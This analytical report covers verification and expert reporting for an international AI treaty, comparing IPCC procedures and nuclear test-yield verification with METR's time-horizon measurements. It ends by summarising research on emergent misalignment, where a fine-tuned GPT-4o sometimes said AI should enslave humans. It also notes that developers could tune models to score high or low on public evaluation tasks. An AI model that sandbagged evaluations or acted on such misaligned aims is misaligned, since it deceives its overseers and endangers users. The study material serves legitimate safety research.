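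Inspectors would need to stay until a state's withdrawal takes effect, because 30,000 chips could complete nearly four training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. Suppliers could make the handover of chips easier to enforce by leasing chips that stop working unless the treaty body renews their permission. Models are harder to recover because the departing state could keep a hidden copy of the weights.

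A state may also leave a treaty because another party broke it. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, no neutral body could settle the question, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The withdrawal punished Russia by freeing the United States to build the missiles, but it freed Russia to build them too.

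### Keeping the limits current

A treaty could keep its compute limit in step with better algorithms in several ways.

| Method | Who must agree | Fastest change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | The head of the expert body | At once, for 30 days | One official can halt an industry |
| Annex changed by majority | A majority of council members voting | About a day | States must accept limits they voted against |
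| Silent approval | Every party, by not objecting | 90 days | Any party can block it |
| Scheduled review | Usually all parties | Every three years | Parties must meet but need not decide |
| Expiry date | Everyone who wants to continue | On the date | No limit at all if talks fail |

The first four rows use figures from the *If Anyone Builds It* version. Its 15-member council has a quorum of ten, so six votes could change a training limit for the whole world. This process is fast enough to keep up with AI, but governments might reasonably object that they never consented to the new limit.

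Courts may object too. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States ratified the treaty, partly because enforcing the decision would have raised doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body.

Scheduled reviews keep treaty changes subject to states' consent, but they often produce no agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. Expiry dates put more pressure on negotiators, but New START still expired without a replacement.

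Several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea never took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. As a compromise, its 1974 replacement lets a technical amendment take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. If the amendment takes effect, parties that objected are not bound by it. An AI treaty could use the same kind of deadline, but a limit on training would fail if objectors could opt out.

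Experts are well placed to judge how fast algorithms are improving, but how much risk to accept is a political question. A treaty could therefore let experts change the limit only within a range that governments had already ratified, such as 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Negotiators could also write automatic reductions into the treaty, as the ozone negotiators did with CFCs. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that fell by two-thirds each year would reach about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years unless the council voted to stop it. A veto would then keep the limit falling, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would keep the limit where it was. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the limit would start to cover harmless university research, and one government could prevent the others from raising it.

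A government that could not accept a new limit could still withdraw, but under either version of the draft it would lose its large chip clusters. That would discourage states from withdrawing after losing a vote, but it would also give them a reason not to join.

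## How expert panels report research to governments

Few of the officials who would set or lower a limit on AI training could judge the research behind it themselves. They would depend on experts to choose the relevant studies, weigh them and summarize the result in a few pages of plain language. At each step, someone can change what the officials read. Climate scientists have the most elaborate procedure for reporting research to governments, and two newer bodies now report on AI.

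### Who can change the words

Two UN bodies, one for weather and one for the environment, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member countries, and its main duty is to review published research through three working groups (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019).

Governments have the most influence at the start and the end. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate scientists. An elected bureau then picks the authors from these nominees. The authors decide which studies to cite and how far to trust them. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The drafts of the 2021 report received about 78,000 comments. The authors may reject a comment, but review editors check that they have considered it.

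Most officials read only the Summary for Policymakers, which is a few dozen pages long. Government delegates must approve each sentence of it by consensus. The authors attend and can resist a change that contradicts the chapters being summarized. Governments accept those chapters without debating each line.

In April 2007, a draft summary expressed "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected, the scientists protested, and the delegates compromised: they kept the claim but deleted the statement of confidence. In 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that rivals would use the categories against them in climate negotiations. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

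Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to insert a falsehood but fairly easy for them to leave something out. A government that has approved every sentence will also find it awkward to dispute the findings later. That would be useful to an AI treaty, whose parties would otherwise argue about the evidence each time someone proposed a new limit. But the IPCC takes five years or more to complete a cycle, and any government can delay approval of a sentence.

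### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use calibrated language, meaning fixed words with defined meanings. Seven of the terms stand for ranges of probability:

- virtually certain (above 99%)
- very likely (above 90%)
- likely (above 66%)
- about as likely as not (33–66%)
- unlikely (below 33%)
- very unlikely (below 10%)
- exceptionally unlikely (below 1%)

The IPCC's probability terms have overlapping ranges. Under its 2010 guidance, "likely" can describe any probability from 66% to 100%. Budescu, Por and Broomell (*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2012) suspect that most people would find this confusing, since few would call something "likely" if they thought it 99% certain.

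A separate set of terms describes confidence, which is how well supported a finding is. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings through discussion, without a formula, into a level of confidence from very low to very high. They normally give a probability only when their confidence is high.

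Both scales are necessary because a probability does not show how much anyone knows. A statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who gives a 50% chance that next year's AI models will hide their abilities from testers may have no idea.

Fixed terms also let governments see how a finding changes without reading the underlying studies. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that humans were causing most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (above 95%) in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

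The percentages are less exact than they look. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate them with two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. He concludes that a likelihood term expresses only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some scoring method. If he is right, treaty drafters should not take "90%" to mean that nine out of ten such findings will turn out to be true.

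### How readers understand the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as IPCC authors intend. They showed 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the wording.

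One group of 65 people had no help interpreting the probability terms. Another 67 could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The other 91 saw a numerical range beside the term in each sentence, as in "very likely (above 90%)".

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
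| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the printed ranges, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". An official who read the same way, told that a model was "very unlikely" to escape from its test environment, would think the chance was one in three.

The volunteers also disagreed more widely than the medians show. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the table helped only a little. In the group with the table, 6% kept entirely to the IPCC's range when asked for the lowest and highest values that "very likely" could mean, compared with 3% of the group without it. Printing the ranges in the text worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

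Some readers saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's, such as one five percentage points wide for "very likely". The ranges these readers gave fitted the IPCC's definitions 39% of the time, compared with 22% for readers who saw the official ranges. This is a reason to print a narrow range, but only when the evidence supports one, because otherwise it gives a false impression of precision.

The team later studied a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that people's politics and views on climate change affected how they read the terms, an effect that had not shown up clearly in Illinois. Adding numbers to the terms helped people regardless of their views. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people in the team's research read "very likely" as 62% on average and "very unlikely" as 41%, much closer together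 than in the first experiment.

In 2014 the team published results from more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who read the IPCC's sentences in 17 languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% understood the IPCC's meaning from words alone and 40% when the sentence included the numerical range. David Budescu suggested to the journalists that some people got the answer wrong even with the range because they could not keep their own opinion of the climate out of their estimates.

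Shreekant Gupta, an IPCC author, wanted the panel to consider the study carefully. Another IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for a change, because none of the policymakers from 195 countries had seriously objected to the wording. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it, since people misread the terms even with the definitions in front of them. Delegates who have argued over a word for hours may understand it better than the members of the public tested in the experiments, but ministers and journalists who read the summary afterwards have not had that practice. The IPCC's 2021 summary still gave the percentages in a footnote.

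Word choice can also affect trust. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) reports that in a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain, some IPCC terms made readers think that scientists were divided or that their predictions were implausible.

Giving a numerical probability for an event does not make a vague description of that event clearer. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. "Serious loss of control" over an AI system would cause the same problem. If a treaty obliged its parties to meet when experts thought such an event "likely", drafters would have to define the event, state what percentage "likely" means and specify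 who makes the estimate.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the first of these reports after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text.

A core team of researchers writes the chapters and takes comments from outside reviewers, including some from companies and campaign groups. An advisory panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, also comments on drafts. Governments can suggest changes through their nominees but cannot veto any of the text. This makes the report much faster to produce than an IPCC assessment, and the team published two shorter updates in late 2025. The drawback is that no government has committed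 to the findings.

The report does not recommend particular policies, and where experts disagree it describes the range of opinion. For example, it records that some experts think loss of control is implausible and others think it likely. This is more honest than a compromise that nobody believes, but it does not tell officials how many experts hold each view. The report also seems to have no IPCC-style table that assigns percentages to words such as "likely".

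### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The members come from all five UN regional groups, with two each from the United States and China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They had full discretion over the content, so no UN body had to approve the findings. The report reflects a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point.

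The panel wrote the report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so the text may not have been through anything like the IPCC's rounds of review. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. Until then, it plans to issue short briefs on urgent subjects as they arise.

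The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military uses of AI. Governments negotiating over those uses would need another source of evidence, and so would anyone worried about a military project to build superintelligence.

The panel defines no scale of confidence or likelihood, but it lists subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs, how much AI would help someone create a pandemic, and whether rules for AI work in practice. This list is useful, but officials still have to guess how confident the panel is about everything else.

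The panel cites one study that found employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. It also cites Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that AI's effects depend on institutions. That may be so, but the studies also looked at different groups of workers, and a reader cannot tell how confident the panel is in its explanation.

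Small changes in wording can also change what a finding means. In the body of the report, the panel writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, this becomes "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", which omits the country, changes "roughly" to "over", and moves the date by five years. The panel also writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only cited source is a blog post by the head of Google about his own company. Neither error affects the panel's main conclusions, but a line-by-line review would probably have caught both.

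The panel also goes further than its mandate suggests, making what many readers would call recommendations. It calls a move from moderating content to regulating system design the "most urgent governance shift required", and says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. A government that dislikes these statements could use them as an excuse to reject the panel's scientific findings as well.

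| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists chosen by an elected bureau | A team led by the chair | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Disagreement | Part of the confidence rating | Writers describe the range of views | Members need not endorse every point |
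| Defined scale | Likelihood and confidence | Apparently none | None |
| Time for a full report | Five years or more | About a year | Three months for the first |

The IPCC's confidence terms are designed for evidence that is limited or disputed, so an AI panel could use them too. Bengio has said that there is less consensus in AI than in climate science, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. Much of the evidence on frontier AI also comes from preprints and the companies' own reports, which other researchers often cannot check. A panel might reasonably avoid a scale for these reasons, but "low confidence" would be a respectable finding about many claims in AI, and it would prevent a government from quoting a tentative result as settled.

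The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report should not count as independent sources either. They share a chair, and the panel cites the report for several central claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### The evidence dilemma

Both AI bodies describe an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they impose costly rules, but by the time the evidence is clear, the rules may come too late to help. This risk is greater than it was with ozone, because new AI abilities can appear between annual reports.

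A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system will cause harm costing 50, and a rule costing 1 would prevent it. If governments act now, they pay 1. If they wait, the evidence will show whether the system is dangerous, but with probability *q* it will come too late. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.1 × (50 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)) = 0.1 + 4.9*q*

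This exceeds 1 when *q* is above about 18%. If the rule's burden is 4, waiting is better until *q* reaches 78%. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone could favour light duties such as keeping logs immediately and still want more evidence before a halt to training. People who estimate the danger differently will also disagree, since at a 2% chance of harm even the lighter rule is never better than waiting.

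In 2025, two groups of researchers published papers on how much evidence AI policy should require. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Companies also hold much of the relevant data, so a government that waits for proof may depend on companies that oppose regulation to provide it. They proposed that governments start with rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

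Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that policy should prioritize evidence and draw on scientific understanding rather than hype. They also wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

Both papers propose using early rules to reduce uncertainty. In the calculation, such rules lower *q*, which makes it safer to wait before imposing expensive measures. The remaining dispute is over what governments should do when the danger is serious and the evidence is still thin.

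Governments can act on uncertain findings under the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Montreal Protocol's first limits on CFCs were precautionary in this sense. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. Miotti and Wasil would put that burden on AI developers.

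The main objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made, is that precaution has its own risks. A government that must avoid every action that might cause serious harm may be unable to either permit or ban a technology. Germany closed nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima and burned more coal in their place, and economists have estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Halting AI could likewise delay medical discoveries or leave software with flaws that a better model would have found.

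This is a strong objection to a rule that considers only the dangers of acting. It is weaker against the Rio version, which requires measures to be cost-effective, and Sunstein himself accepts extra precaution against some catastrophes. The hard part is estimating the chance that evidence will arrive too late. The UN panel warns that it might, but gives no probability or level of confidence.

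## From measurements to policy text: nuclear test yields and AI task lengths

An official who reads a measurement needs to know its unit, its margin of error and how scientists used instrument readings to estimate the quantity that matters for policy. When the United States accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s of breaking a limit on nuclear test yields, much of the dispute was about how to estimate yields from those readings. The UN panel's July 2026 report raises similar problems with a measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete.

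### How seismologists estimate the size of an explosion

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither government could observe the other's yields from abroad, but both had seismometers, which record how strongly the ground shakes.

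Seismologists express the shaking as a magnitude, on a scale where one extra unit means ground motion ten times as large. At a given test site, magnitude and yield are related by:

m = a + b log<sub>10</sub>(Y)

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a depends on how well the local rock transmits the shaking, and b shows how fast magnitude rises with yield. Seismologists find both by recording explosions whose yield they already know. The United States had published enough of its own yields for them to do this in Nevada, but they had no such list for the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan.

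*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the two sites have very different geology. Nevada lies on young, hot and possibly partly molten rock, which absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion produces a much stronger signal far away. With the constants commonly used for each site, a magnitude of 6.1 converts to very different yields.

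| Test site | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | About 490 kilotons |
| Eastern Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | About 160 kilotons |

A Soviet test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would register a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

### Bias and random error

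Using the wrong constants biases every estimate in the same direction, and measurements also vary at random. The Office of Technology Assessment expresses the overall uncertainty as a factor. If the best estimate is 150 kilotons and the factor is 2, the true yield has a 95% chance of lying between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Officials usually cited a factor of 2 uncertainty in the yields of Soviet tests. Most seismologists thought newer methods could reduce it to about 1.5, and that calibrating the site could bring it close to the 1.3 they achieved in Nevada. Combining three independent methods, each with a factor of 2 uncertainty, also gives about 1.5. But combining methods reduces only random error, so if seismologists assumed Nevada's geology in all three, the estimates would be wrong even though they agreed with one another.

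A factor-of-2 uncertainty does not give a government room to test at up to 300 kilotons, according to the study, because the government cannot predict which way the random error will go in any one test. If it tests ten times at 200 kilotons and the errors are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one test will appear to exceed 300. However, ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also have a 22% chance of producing such a reading. One high estimate is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and analysts have to look at the whole series.

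### The accusation against the Soviet Union

In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The statement gave no probability for "likely".

The evidence of Soviet violations was weak. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about ten of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and even that number depended on the method used. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at the limit, roughly half its tests should appear slightly above it. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. One of these studies came from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Senate committee heard its conclusion 12 days before the administration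 sent Congress its accusation.

Neither country had ratified the treaty, although both had said they would respect the limit. The US Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Yet ratification would have improved the measurements, because it would have obliged both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. Even then, the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

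### Measuring together

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock, without using seismic magnitude. The system had an uncertainty factor of about 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons, but it required foreign staff at every test and could not detect a secret test.

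In August and September 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions in this way. These Joint Verification Experiments gave each side a yield it had measured itself and could use to check the seismic constants. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) applied constants derived before the Soviet test to seismic records of that test and estimated its yield at 113 kilotons. Under the formulas above, someone using the Nevada constants would estimate about 360 kilotons for an explosion of that size in Kazakhstan.

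Better constants also improve yield estimates for past tests, because the seismic records still exist. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) estimated yields for 96 explosions at the Soviet Shagan River site, going back to 1965. They used the standard magnitude and two other measures of an explosion's size.

After the joint experiments, the governments negotiated a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements of the larger tests. The treaty finally entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new rules.

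Scientists had started work much earlier on the measurements for a complete ban. In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design and test a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group left governments to decide whether the system performed well enough for a treaty. It held its first large trial in 1984, when 37 countries shared basic readings, such as when seismic waves arrived at each station. In the second trial, in 1991, countries also exchanged full recordings. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began only in 1994, and a third trial ran alongside them from 1995.

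That work became the basis of the test ban's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not yet in force. The trials let negotiators argue about how a real system performed, which is much easier than arguing about a hypothetical one.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Many people now judge AI progress by METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

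METR explains its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

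p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)<sup>k</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1 would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately. But an official deciding whether to let an agent run a power grid would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

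### Results and margins of error

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. Later that year METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's real ability, but it had too few long tasks in its tests to rule it out.

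In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of its interval fell to about 12 hours. The larger suite improved the measurement, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks.

Some of the errors may also be systematic. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised recent horizon estimates by up to a quarter. Errors in the human times probably also make the best models' 50% horizons look too long (METR 2026). METR estimated with one approach that correcting for this would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

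In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model can complete almost all of those tasks, researchers can tell that it is very capable but not how long a task it could complete.

### Several doubling times

The rate of progress is uncertain too, and the choice of starting date changes it a lot.

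| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to January 2026 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 (METR) | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to January 2026 (METR) | 89 days | 17 times |
| Before October 2024 (UN panel's chart) | 6.6 months | 3.5 times |
| Since October 2024 (UN panel's chart) | 4.6 months | 6 times |

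Most of these figures can be true at once, because progress seems to have sped up. But the shorter periods include fewer models, so one unusual result can change the trend. The mix of tasks also affects the trend.

Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster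 during those years but cannot explain the growth since then.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with full instructions and results that a computer can score. The people who set the times had no prior knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would often be much faster.

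In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work shows a very different trend. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could do inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This evidence is useful because it comes from actual use, but employees choose which tasks to give the models and may have started handing over harder ones as the models improved.

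METR has since broadened its tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

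### What the UN summary kept and left out

In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI measures progress by the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete. It cites one study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. If that rate continues, the panel says, agents will soon be able to do work that now takes a programmer days or weeks.

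These sentences keep some important caveats by attributing the finding to one study, limiting it to certain software tasks and making the forecast conditional. The summary also says, a little earlier, that AI's reliability and ability to carry out complex projects are still limited.

But it does not mention the 50% success rate, so a reader would probably take "can accomplish" to mean that the systems usually succeed. "Four to seven months" looks like a margin of error around one rate, but it mainly reflects slower growth in earlier years and faster growth recently, so "this rate" could mean either the slower or the faster one. Starting from 16 hours, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks in about nine months if it doubled every four months, and in about 16 months if it doubled every seven. "Soon" could describe either, and the systems would still fail half the time on tasks of that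 length.

A chart in the body of the report restores some of the detail.

| Caveat | Executive summary | Chart and caption |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are mostly software | Kept | Kept, with research tasks added |
| Length means human working time | Implied | Stated |
| The model succeeds half the time | Missing | Missing |
| Each horizon has a wide margin of error | Missing | Missing |
| The doubling time depends on the period | Merged into one range | Two periods shown separately |
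| Values above 16 hours are unreliable | Missing | Missing |

The labels on the chart's scale stop at four hours, far short of the "weeks" in the summary. Elsewhere in the body, the panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on some research engineering tasks lasting up to two hours, but that success rates fall on eight-hour tasks. It adds that these results are old enough that they should be read as a minimum for what agents can do now. The summary would have been better with a sentence about how success falls as tasks get longer.

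Many readers may never see the chart, because the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. The Panel released both on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss them.

Other organisations have simplified the measure further. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's score as the "longest task that the model can complete", which also omits the success rate. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, although the 2025 paper reported seven. Neither mistake exaggerates much by itself, but a minister's speechwriter who combined them would claim that a model can reliably complete the longest task on the chart and that models are improving almost twice as fast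 as the original study found.

A more accurate summary would be only a few words longer: "On one set of well-defined software tasks, the length of task that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every four or five months since. Estimates for the newest systems are very uncertain."

### Writing a measurement into a treaty

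A vague sentence in a treaty could determine who has broken the rules. Suppose a treaty required inspections of any model with a time horizon above three hours. METR's original suite put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, while the larger suite put it at 3 hours 34 minutes. The same model would therefore need inspection only under the larger suite. The treaty would have to name the suite as well as the limit, much as a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests needs a formula for estimating yield from seismic readings at a given site.

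A treaty would also need a rule for uncertain results. If the trigger were a task length of eight hours, the first estimate for Opus 4.5 would be below it, but the estimate's uncertainty interval would extend well above it. An inspection could reasonably start when the upper end of the interval crosses the trigger, because an unnecessary visit would do little harm. A government would want stronger evidence before it accepted sanctions. The Office of Technology Assessment argued similarly about nuclear tests that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without making a political judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

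The study also suggested lowering the nuclear limit in stages. Governments could begin at 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, while building a network designed to monitor tests down to one or two kilotons. They would lower the limit once experience showed that the network worked. AI negotiators could take the same approach with a capability trigger, starting at a level that tests can measure reliably and paying for longer test tasks before they need them.

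Calibration will be harder for AI, however. A nuclear explosion has a true yield, and a crushed cable provides a way to measure it without seismology. A model's time horizon is defined only relative to a particular set of tasks, so two laboratories using different tasks could get different answers without either making a mistake. The best check is probably for both sides to run the same secret tasks on the same model and time their own experts on them.

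AI developers can also influence a model's measured task length more easily than a bomb maker can influence a measured yield. In 2025 METR's suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that then mattered most for leading models. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained its model to score high or low on them. Secret tasks would help, but somebody would have to keep replacing them.

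The 1974 treaty sets its limit in a few short articles. The 1990 protocol on how to measure compliance is many times longer because it includes all these details.

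## From experiments to recommendations with stated caveats

A treaty needs precise measurements, but a measurement alone does not tell a government what to do. Researchers often give their advice in the last paragraph of a paper, where a reader cannot easily tell which parts follow from the experiment and which reflect the author's preferences. Answering six questions in order makes the difference easier to see:

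1. What did the researchers observe?
2. In which systems, and under what conditions?
3. How far is the result likely to hold elsewhere?
4. What harm does it bear on?
5. Which action does that much confidence justify?
6. What new evidence would change the advice?

Evidence can answer the first two questions and help with the next two. The fifth also needs a value judgement about how much cost or delay is worth accepting to avoid a harm that may never happen, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about that.

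### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way could make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, and sometimes gave dangerous advice to a user who had only complained of boredom.

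A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. The researchers discarded incoherent answers and counted the remaining answers that scored below 30 as misaligned.

| Model | Further training | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Eight chosen questions | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | Same eight | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Flawed code that the user had requested for a security class | Same eight | About 0% |
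| GPT-4o | Flawed code, undisclosed | Same eight | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Flawed code, undisclosed | A longer list, fixed before testing | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | Flawed code, undisclosed | Same eight | About 5% |

A control group trained on secure code showed no such effect, so further training on programming was not the cause. The effect also almost vanished when the user in the examples had a good reason for requesting flawed code, so the flawed code by itself was not the cause either. The effect seems to depend on the assistant deceiving somebody in the examples.

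The gap between 20% and 6% shows how much a rate depends on the questions. Neither figure estimates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

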